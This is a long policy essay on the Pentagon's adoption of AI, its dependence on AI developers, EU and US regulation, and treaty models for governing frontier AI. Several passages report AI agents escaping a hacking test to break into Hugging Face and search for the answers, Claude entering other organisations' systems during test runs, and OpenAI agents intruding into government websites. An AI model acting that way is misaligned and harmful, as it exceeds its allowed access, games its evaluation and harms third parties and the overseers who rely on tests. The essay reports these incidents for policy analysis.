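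The Pentagon's AI launch was hasty. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on work computers, and people in at least one army office wondered whether hackers had put it there. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for an "AI-first" force that made speed the priority. Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the strategy required the department to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not behave quite as intended.

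In February 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the rollout, said GenAI.mil had 1.2 million users, who were using it at "a very basic level" for tasks such as research, spreadsheets and job descriptions (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI use*). By late May it had 1.3 million users, who had entered 57 million prompts (CDO Magazine, *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations*, 2026). That is about 44 prompts per user in five and a half months, or two a week, so many of those users can only have tried it a few times. Use may have risen sharply since, as an official claimed more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

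Officials also cite large time savings. Michael said AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). An army captain said an AI agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cybersecurity task from 100 hours to 15 (MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*). Both claims come from people responsible for the tools, and neither figure includes time spent checking the results.

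The audit evidence mostly concerns oversight, and it is worse. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" programme in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). The programme is meant to make AI trustworthy enough for soldiers to adopt it quickly. The office running it had filled three of its ten posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), and its coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Auditors also questioned officials from ten AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor it in service, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some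 of the projects were at an early stage, and the ten cannot represent the hundreds under way.

| Measure | Figure | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maven Smart System users | Over 20,000 (May 2025), perhaps 80,000 a year later | The later figure is CSIS's estimate from a growth rate claimed by Palantir |
| Maven Smart System contract | $480 million (2024), $1.3 billion (2025) | Ceilings, not money spent |
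| Maven Smart System and a related network, 2027 | $2.3 billion | Budget request |
| GenAI.mil users | 1.7 million (August 2026) | Pentagon announcement |
| AI projects and uses | 378 (February 2026) | Pentagon's count, given to GAO |
| Responsible AI tasks unfinished | 29 of 64 (April 2026) | Audit |

### What slows adoption down

The Pentagon's organisational capital limits its ability to absorb AI more than money does, even where the obstacles look like problems of money or technology. In Horowitz's terms, the financial intensity of buying AI is low for the Pentagon. Its 2025 contracts with the four AI developers could cost at most $800 million together, and Tom's Hardware puts the 2026 defence budget at $1.01 trillion.

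The Pentagon, for example, starts planning a year's spending about two years ahead, and Congress then approves the money for particular purposes. If Congress misses its October deadline, a stopgap law usually keeps existing programmes going and blocks new ones. This process suits a ship that takes eight years to build. But *The Price of Progress* estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a plan made two years ahead could be wrong about the price by a factor of 25 to 100. Stanley proposes paying for licences and letting the supplier update the software during the licence period, which solves the budgeting problem by leaving more of the technology under the supplier's control.

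Security accreditation causes another delay. Software needs a formal approval, called an "authority to operate", before it can run on a military network. Stanley called this a bottleneck and said that the whole process from a call for proposals to approval "could be 18 months", according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to ten months, so if a new model took 18 months to be approved, an equally good open-weight model would already have been available for at least eight months. Once a platform such as GenAI.mil has approval, new models can reach it faster. Adding models to classified networks is harder. Michael said that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor there, Anthropic, and could not simply switch on another model.

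Accreditation is mainly an organisational problem, but it also makes the technology more expensive. A company has to adapt and maintain a separate version of its product for one customer, so a commercial technology becomes partly a military one. Large firms can afford this more easily than small ones, which leaves the government with fewer suppliers.

Many projects also stall between a successful prototype and a funded programme. The office that pays for experiments is often not the one that would have to buy and maintain the result, and the second office may have no money set aside. A "program of record" solves this because it has its own line in the budget. Part of Maven got that status in 2023 at the agency that analyses satellite images, according to Palantir. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the same status for the Maven Smart System in March 2026, nine years after the project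 began, to give it stable funding. American forces were already using the system in the war with Iran. Feinberg also expected the new status to bring rigorous testing standards and clear accountability, according to Bloomberg (2026).

Promotion is the most purely organisational of these obstacles. Boards of senior officers decide promotions and tend to value careers like their own. GAO's *Air Force: Actions Needed to Strengthen Management of Unmanned Aerial System Pilots* (2014) found that drone pilots had done worse than the average officer at 20 of 24 promotion boards since 2006. This was partly because the air force had sent less competitive officers to fly drones, which itself shows that it ranked the job low. Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1926 by requiring commanders of aircraft carriers to be aviators or trained aerial observers. In September 2026 Hegseth announced a new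 command for autonomous weapons, which could give specialists their own career path if it also controls promotions.

The Pentagon has trouble even identifying its AI specialists. GAO recommended that it fully define its AI workforce, and that recommendation remains open. The Pentagon's AI office used to report to the deputy secretary but moved under the research and engineering branch in August 2025, and its officials gave the restructuring as a reason for leaving posts empty. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that the Pentagon and three civilian agencies did not systematically record what they learned from buying AI, such as which terms on data rights or testing had worked. Without such records, an agency enters each negotiation like a first-time buyer, while the supplier has negotiated with many agencies.

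Governments can still adopt what firms build. The army captain's team works inside units, builds tools with the people who will use them and trains some of those users to spread the tools. Stanley said that the most successful organisations had changed how they operate, while others had only automated what they already did, a pattern that Horowitz's theory predicts.

### What Ukraine did differently

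Ukraine has adopted commercial technology much faster and with far less money. Delta, its main digital map of the battlefield, grew out of the work of a volunteer group. It combines drone video, satellite images and reports from the ground, much as Maven does. Soldiers and small workshops also turned hobby drones into weapons that cost a few hundred dollars each. Under a government scheme, units upload videos of their strikes, earn points for confirmed hits and spend the points on drones in an online market. The soldiers who use the drones therefore choose them, and a good design wins orders within weeks. In 2024 Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch, which put drone officers under commanders from their own field.

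Low financial intensity explains part of this, since each drone was cheap enough for single units to experiment with. But Ukraine's army changed despite being old by Horowitz's measure and having habits inherited from the Soviet Union, so organisational capital can evidently grow under threat. Russia's army, which was larger and had habits at least as fixed, also adapted. In 2024 it was the first to use large numbers of drones guided through optical fibre, which jamming cannot stop. Ukraine's early skill with drones saved it from worse losses but did not give it a lasting advantage.

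Much of this would not work for the Pentagon in peacetime. Ukrainian commanders could skip tests and paperwork because delay meant more deaths, and they learned something from every failed drone the next day. An American office that skipped the same checks would take the risk without learning as much. The United States also plans for a possible war across the Pacific, where a drone with a range of 20 kilometres is of little use. And crews, manufacturers and members of Congress will defend the budgets of its expensive aircraft and ships, while Ukraine had far fewer of these to protect.

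Ownership is the difference that matters most for AI. A Ukrainian unit can open a drone, change its radio and buy the next one from someone else. The unit still depends on Chinese parts, but many companies sell them. Ukraine could not modify or replace Starlink in the same way, and a government cannot do so with a frontier model that runs on its developer's computers.

### Ordinary firms and Ding's theory

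Most companies have not adopted AI either, even though they don't answer to generals or accreditation boards. The share of American firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. This measure counts every firm equally, so a bakery where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts as much as a bank that has reorganised its lending around AI.

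Software companies are among the heaviest users of AI, but even there output lags behind coding activity. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Someone still has to review the code, test it, decide what is worth building and find people who want it. Some of the extra code may also have been worth little.

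This supports Ding's claim that the gains from a general-purpose technology come late, after organisations have changed around it, but gives less support to his explanation of the delay. Ding stresses the supply of people with ordinary engineering skill, and software companies have more of those people than almost anyone. If these companies too are slow to turn AI into products, they may lack judgement and management, or customers. AI could even make the supply of engineers matter less by letting people with little training write programs, although the small rise in releases suggests that writing code was never the only difficulty.

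Neither set of figures can test his main claim, about which countries rise. Testing it would require the same measurements in China over a much longer period. The figures are still a reason for caution about the Pentagon's numbers, because counts of users and prompts are far more like measures of coding activity than of finished software.

### Legal authority without know-how

A government needs more than legal authority to control a system it has bought. To enforce a term of use, its officials must be able to tell whether the system breaks it. To stop using the system, they need a replacement. If only the maker can provide these things, the government depends on the maker even when the law is entirely on the government's side.

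Michael has promised that the Pentagon will never again rely on a single model, and its agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI make that easier. But the Pentagon is also coming to depend on the companies' expertise. According to Rosen, OpenAI's agreement places the company's security-cleared engineers inside the Pentagon. These engineers may be the people best able to explain why a model has failed, but they work for the company that made it. In 2025 Hegseth also cut about half the staff of the office that independently tests weapons. The government could hire more experts of its own, but judging by the Pentagon's vacancies, this does not seem to be a priority.

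Allied governments are in an even weaker position. British forces get Anthropic's models through Palantir, so an American decision to exclude Anthropic could require them to change software they chose themselves. Stanley said allies often agree with the Pentagon's aims but lack its resources and experience. They also lack its legal power over the companies.

Palantir says its software works with many AI models, so the Pentagon should eventually be able to replace Claude inside Maven. Replacing Palantir would be much harder. Stanley said in September 2026 that the Maven Smart System had already replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems, and he wants to add supply chains and budgets to it. Each addition makes the system more useful but also gives the Pentagon more to rebuild if it ever stops using Palantir. The Pentagon can legally end the contract, but its targeting staff would have to go back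 to moving data by hand until someone built a substitute.

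## What the shift means for domestic rules

A government that depends on a company for its software can still bind that company by law. By December 2026, the European Union and several American states had passed laws aimed at AI developers, while the US government relied mostly on export controls and voluntary promises. The three views of who controls AI suggest quite different laws.

### What each view recommends

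If Horowitz is right that the advantage goes to those who adopt AI well, a government should focus mainly on improving its own use of AI by hiring technical staff, approving software faster and keeping several suppliers. Restricting developers would gain it little, because rivals would soon sell something similar. But criminals can adopt AI too, and a government's own skill with it only partly protects the public.

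If AI spreads quickly, the timing of rules matters as well. Legislators could start with reporting duties and add stricter ones as they learn which harms are real. They can act too early or too late. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a licensing scheme for AI chips that covered most of the world, and the next administration rescinded it in November 2026 without ever having enforced it. The EU agreed its AI Act in 2024 but could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026.

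People who expect a takeover want the state to own the developers or at least be able to command them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, comes close to giving the state that power to command. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

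If firms have become powers in their own right, the law should treat them as partly public bodies. American law treated railways and telephone companies this way, requiring them to serve all customers on published terms. A frontier developer under similar duties would have to give reasons for refusing a customer and notice before cutting one off. Applied strictly, these duties would have forbidden Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, so they would need a safety exception and someone to decide when it applied.

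*Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro, 2026) argues that Congress should set the limits on military use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, since a limit that exists only in a contract lasts until one side has enough leverage to remove it. Daniel Castro works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think-tank.

### Where a rule can bite

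A rule can apply to the companies that supply chips, the developer that trains a model, the deployer (a business or agency that builds a service on the model) or the user.

| Point | Actors it reaches | What the state must see | How it fails once models spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip supplier | One main manufacturer, a few designers and the data centres they supply | Who buys the chips, where they are and who rents them | Running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did |
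| Developer | About ten with the most advanced models | Training runs, test results and accidents inside the company | Copies keep working whatever the developer does |
| Deployer | Probably over a million in the United States alone | What each service does and to whom | Criminal and foreign deployers ignore the rule |
| User | Hundreds of millions | What individuals do, usually after the harm | A private copy leaves no record with any company |

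The figure for developers comes from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, who said the European Commission, the EU's executive, had sent questions about safety to about ten companies and about copyright to about twenty, including Chinese ones, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. A small office can keep track of ten companies but not a million deployers, so rules for deployers depend on complaints, spot checks and the honesty of most businesses.

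Rules on use can still work if users go through a few intermediaries. On 2 December 2026 the EU banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta that day how they were keeping such apps from spreading. These requests may remove more apps than many prosecutions would, but they will not stop someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer.

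Laws on developers also need a way to identify the leading ones, and American bills use the computing power used in training. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A company that trained only models the size of Kimi K2.5 (about 6 × 10²⁴ operations) would be far below the threshold, although that model slightly outscored Grok 4. A fixed threshold covers the first developer to reach an ability but misses those that reach it a few months later with less computing power. Lowering the threshold every year would cover more of these followers, but also universities and small firms whose models are not dangerous.

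### What a rule on the leading developers buys

Suppose a leading developer has a model with a new and dangerous ability, and the law makes it wait D months before release. A follower that the law does not cover will have the same ability in L months and will publish it. The delay before anyone can get the ability is the shorter of the two:

delay = min(D, L)

Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at four months. With that lag, a compulsory two-month test delays access to a new ability by two months. A one-year or permanent ban delays it by four months, after which the ban still costs the developer sales but no longer keeps the ability from anyone. Such rules therefore give time to prepare, but only up to about the length of the followers' lag.

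Four months is enough for some preparations. If the developer gives the model to a web browser's maintainers on the first day, they can use it to find flaws in the browser and release fixes within weeks. Public bodies have moved more slowly. The Commission sent its first questions to developers on 24 August 2026 and its follow-up questions about specific accidents on 6 November, a gap that would have used up 74 of the roughly 120 days. A four-month delay therefore mostly helps those who have already decided who gets the model first and what they will do with it.

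The formula can be wrong in both directions because it assumes that L stays the same whatever happens to the leader. Followers who can't train on the leader's answers probably take longer to catch up, but customers who can't buy from the leader may pay the followers, who can then buy more chips. If someone steals the weights and publishes them, L falls to almost nothing. L also differs between abilities, and was nearly seven months on AISI's simulated attack.

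A rule that stops training could also make the most capable developer one that the government does not regulate. If the leader is barred from training for a year and followers outside the government's control are four months behind, they catch up in the fourth month and may be ahead for the other eight.

Delaying a model's release also doesn't prevent harm that the model causes before then. In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the agents were taking a test of hacking ability, found an unknown flaw that let them reach the internet, and searched for the answers. Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems. Only a rule that covers testing and internal use could have applied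 to these cases.

Developer rules control D. Chip export controls are mainly an attempt to lengthen L.

### Chip export controls

American export controls restricted which chips Chinese companies could buy, but not what they could rent in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. A seller now needs a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies based in China or 21 other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

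By a rough calculation, 750 H100s would need over ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but only about seven months for one the size of Kimi K2.5's. This assumes that each chip runs at around 40% of its rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is typical for training. So the limit keeps a Chinese company from training a frontier-size model in one rented data centre, but still lets it train a good model that trails the frontier. The company could also rent just under the limit in several unconnected data centres, though it would have trouble training one model across them.

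To apply the rule, officials have to know who owns each customer. They have given much of this work to data centres, exporters and foreign chip factories, which must investigate direct and indirect ownership, as Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need licences too, because the department thinks buyers there are more likely to pass chips on.

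The government has also been willing to let China buy some of the chips directly. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, more than four times the number in xAI's Colossus in early 2025. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none had shipped by then, and that Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Members of Congress want to use the annual defence bill to permanently ban China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. If the approved chips had arrived, they would probably have shortened the followers' lag by more than the November rule can lengthen it.

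### The European Union's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test their models and order changes. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Officials may also interview a company's staff, according to WTOP News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). On paper, this gives the EU two of the four powers over models it did not build, the power to set terms and the power to deny access to its market.

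So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It had sent more than 30 requests for information by the time The New Indian Express published *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, which puts the office's staff at about 125. Mätzler, who represents some of the companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers with the riskiest models got extra questions in the first round. As of October, the Commission had not found any breach.

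Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers accidents like the one at Hugging Face, and a court may have to decide. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, say this leaves Europeans unprotected. The Commission replies that it can act during testing if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU market.

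It is also uncertain whether the EU would use its strongest power. If it shut out a leading American model, European businesses would lose access to it, and Trump has already threatened the EU over fines on American technology companies.

### American laws and the White House Accord

No federal statute in the United States specifically covers the safety of frontier models, so states have written their own laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring safety audits. California passed laws in autumn 2026 to set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

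The Trump administration has tried to stop some of these laws. In February 2026 it wrote to a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. The bill, written by a Republican, had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

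Technology companies want a single national standard. At a debate in December, Matt Schruers, who heads one of their trade associations, said that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His argument is fair for rules on chatbots or age checks but weak for laws that start at 10²⁶ training operations, since no small business trains models that large. The FRONTIER Act would originally have barred states from adding duties on audits and incident reports. In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, changed that provision to keep stricter state laws in force, but her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the change. A separate Senate draft would impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would override state laws, according to *Senate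 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

For now, the main federal measure on safety is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee all this. The Accord doesn't specify a common test or a government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

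The signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI) agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they are to have the internal team and the auditor by the end of the year and minimum standards by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by that January date too. By then, four months will have passed since the signing, which is as long as the average lead over open models.

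The Accord is voluntary but may still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, including for companies that did not sign. If a model causes harm, a court considering negligence could ask why the developer had no outside auditor when its competitors did.

The meeting was with the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that Trump set up on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The group coordinates policy and has to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February. The Justice Department has its own task force, which deals with foreign agents, criminals and fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

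### Evaluators inside and outside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer and can watch a model while the company trains and tests it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for such evaluators in September 2026, in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed his company to having them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could have noticed something like the Hugging Face attack while it was happening, which an auditor who visits once a year could not. But the developer decides whether to let them in and can ask them to leave unless a law or contract protects them.

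Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate on how fast they develop AI. Competitors who agree to slow down look a lot like a cartel, and plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the idea. A statute would avoid this problem because companies obeying the law would not need an agreement with their rivals.

Unlike embedded evaluators, public institutes are independent of AI developers, but they work from outside the firms. Britain's AISI has tested many leading models, but no law requires developers to provide them. The scheme Trump ordered in June 2026 for the US government to examine frontier models before release is also voluntary. The EU's AI Office has a legal right to test models, yet it took months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos because of American export-control orders, and an official admitted that this could happen again. A right to inspect is of little use during a four-month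 lead if another government can delay access for most of that time.

### Company disclosure and government discretion

Every one of these rules depends on information that the developer has first, and events in 2026 give little reason to trust companies to pass it on. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the company told the Australian government through a public mailbox on 10 September, then left the case off a list of incidents it published days later. In other cases the company had nothing to disclose because it had not noticed the incident. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered that OpenAI's agents had got into US government websites.

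Virkkunen similarly said in Lisbon in November that companies had reported incidents as the AI Act requires, but sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). A legal duty to report helps when a company would otherwise stay silent about an incident, but detecting incidents the company doesn't know about requires monitoring, either by the company or by someone else.

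Under the Accord, the outside auditor reports to the company's board, and no public authority receives the reports. Financial auditing once had a similar weakness, because auditors depended on the firms they checked. After the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, Congress kept private auditors but created a public board to inspect their work. California's validation process is a step toward similar public oversight.

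Stronger regulators bring the risk of capture, where an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body, which would define how companies report incidents. A more troubling example comes from export controls, where Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, over suspected smuggling. The case moved to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, according to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues cite. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only in November 2026, after a public scandal.

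An agency can also misuse its powers for political ends. The two courts in the Anthropic case disagreed about whether officials had done so. Emil Michael, who wrote the government's memo against the company, is now one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. Under the FRONTIER Act, a cabinet member would decide whether a company's model was an imminent danger, and companies would deal with that official knowing what had happened to Anthropic.

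These dangers are greater for some rules than for others. Officials who can block a model have a great deal of power to reward or punish a company. A duty to report accidents and admit inspectors gives them little such power, especially if it covers all large developers and the reports go to more than one agency. This is a reason to make reporting duties broad and blocking powers narrow, with a legal test for blocking a model and a judge who can review each order.

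The review would have to be quick. Anthropic won a first order against the government within a month of suing, but the final ruling in Lin's court took more than five months. A company that loses a four-month lead to an unlawful order can win its case and still not regain the lead. Congress could make emergency orders lapse after a few weeks unless a judge extends them. The June order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks.

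## What the shift means for agreements between states

A treaty binds only the states that join it, while domestic law also binds companies. If the United States and China signed an agreement on frontier models, companies would control most of what it covered, because they run the models, keep the logs of what their agents have done, and employ the people who can interpret those logs. Each government would have to make its own companies comply and then convince the other government that they had.

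International law gives governments little reason to oversee private AI companies. A state is generally responsible for a private company's conduct only if it directs or controls that conduct, so a country harmed by a foreign company's AI may have no claim against the company's home state. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, changes this little. It covers governments' use of AI, but each member chooses how to deal with private companies, and none has to apply the treaty to national security.

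### Limits on particular uses

*AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) repeats Horowitz's comparison of AI with electricity. A ban on electricity would have shut down hospitals as well as gun turrets, and no country would have accepted it. A ban on AI would have the same problem. But states can forbid one use of a technology and allow the rest. A 1995 protocol bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, while surgeons, builders and soldiers still use lasers for other purposes.

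Limits on AI would still be hard to check, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about the rest of a country's military or economy. AI, by contrast, is used throughout both, and its military and civilian versions can look identical. Inspectors might have to see code, training data and plans for using the system, which would reveal trade secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

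Confidence-building measures ask for less. They make a state's behaviour easier to predict without limiting what weapons it may have. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, proposed several for military AI:

- Officers and researchers from rival countries would discuss the risks, and governments would explain how they test military AI before using it.
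- An agreement would set rules for encounters between autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles, as a 1972 agreement did for American and Soviet warships that met at sea. States could also mark these machines to show how autonomous they are.
- States would keep autonomous systems out of certain areas.
- People would keep control of any decision to launch nuclear weapons.

Governments can keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons without any company's help, because they own the weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that principle in November 2024. It is harder for a government to explain how a military system was tested if the system relies on a company's model, such as Claude or Gemini, because the developer did much of the testing and may know more about the results than the army does.

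Vaynman and Volpe propose agreements to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Armed forces could run it on separate hardware and isolated networks, or add technical markers that civilian models lack. Nuclear missiles and space rockets once looked much the same on the ground, but by the 1970s observers could tell them apart because only the missiles sat in hardened silos. Vaynman and Volpe want an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to set such standards. Companies would join because they could charge governments higher prices, keep access to markets and get help with the cost of complying. The Pentagon has so far done the opposite by giving its staff, through GenAI.mil, models from the same families that companies sell to everyone else.

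### Inspecting chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, regulates companies through their governments. Every member must pass laws that bind people and businesses on its territory, and set up a national office to deal with industry. Companies that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts report to that office. The government passes the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which sends inspectors to check them.

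Phosgene was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year has to declare it, and one that makes more than 200 tonnes is open to inspection. Inspectors give five days' notice and stay for up to 24 hours. Before the Covid pandemic, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year among the roughly 5,000 plants open to inspection.

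The chemical industry helped to design this system and mostly supported it. Inspectors can analyse samples with software that reports only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so they don't have to learn a company's recipes. Members had to stop trading some chemicals with countries that stayed out. American manufacturers stood to lose export sales if the United States did not join, and they lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty.

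AI has some of the same advantages. A small number of companies build frontier models, they need large numbers of chips that officials can count, and they want access to foreign markets. But no test of a model works like chemical sampling, which lets inspectors settle a narrow question without learning much else. Amounts are also a weaker guide to danger. Thirty tonnes of phosgene are as dangerous now as in 1997, but a fixed amount of computing trains a better model every year, and anyone who steals one copy of a model can make more.

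The Chemical Weapons Convention also has weaknesses. A member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. American law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. OPCW investigators found that Syria's air force kept using chemical weapons after the country joined in 2013.

AI could also make the chemical lists less useful. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes how a small American drug company used AI to look for toxic molecules and found 40,000 candidates within hours. The convention bans any toxic chemical made as a weapon, listed or not, but routine declarations depend heavily on lists of known chemicals.

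### Supervising companies in space

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow companies too. They compromised in Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which lets companies operate in space. A state must authorise and continuously supervise their activities, and is internationally responsible for them. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object, or arranges its launch, must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault.

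This gives governments a strong reason to license space companies, and they do. In January 2018 an American start-up, Swarm Technologies, put four tiny satellites into orbit on an Indian rocket after the US communications regulator had refused permission because it feared they were too small to track. Although the launch took place in India, Swarm was still subject to US rules, and the regulator fined it $900,000.

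An Article VI for AI would make the American government responsible for OpenAI's agents wherever they caused trouble. It would not require foreign inspectors in data centres, so it would avoid much of the problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe. Most frontier developers also have an obvious home state.

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, but a similar rule would be harder to apply to AI. A government can see a rocket launch and usually knows about it months ahead, whereas a company can start an AI agent at any moment and the government may never hear of it. Anyone can also run an open-weight model, so its developer's home state could not supervise every user and would be unlikely to agree to pay for any harm they caused. The 1967 treaty was also easier to accept because almost no private space industry existed yet. Under a similar treaty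 for AI, the United States would be taking responsibility for several of its largest companies.

Article VI also does not specify how closely a state must supervise its companies. The United States licensed SpaceX, but this did not prevent the Starlink outage around Kherson.

### Owning the system together

Through Intelsat, states shared a commercial technology by buying it jointly. In 1964 the United States and ten other countries agreed to set up a single global system of communications satellites. Governments signed one agreement, and the bodies that ran each country's telecommunications signed another and put in the money. The American member was Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose. It began with 61% of the shares and managed the system.

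Later, each country's share of the satellites depended on how many calls it sent through them. New agreements in 1973 kept any one member from casting more than 40% of the votes on the board. By the end of the century Intelsat had more than 140 members, including many that could never have built a satellite.

The United States had unusual leverage because it was the only country that could launch large satellites for the others. When France and West Germany built their own satellite, Symphonie, Washington agreed to launch it only if they did not use it commercially. This condition protected Intelsat but also helped persuade Europeans to build the Ariane rocket. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival system, Intersputnik. In 1984 the Reagan administration decided to allow private American competitors, and Intelsat became an ordinary company in 2001.

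AI is expensive enough to make sharing attractive, and the United States has the strongest position, as it did when Intelsat was founded. But Intelsat had no existing commercial satellite businesses to displace, and most of its members had national telephone monopolies that could bring in all the customers. An AI equivalent would have to buy out or compete with companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It seems more realistic for countries without frontier developers to share computing power or a model of their own. They could then build a system and set the terms of its use, but they could not stop others from building theirs.

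### Who enforces a rule, and at what stage

Emery-Xu and colleagues classify rules for technology by who enforces them and when they apply. A rule can apply while someone develops the technology, when it spreads to others, or when someone uses it.

| Stage | Professions and companies | National governments | International bodies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
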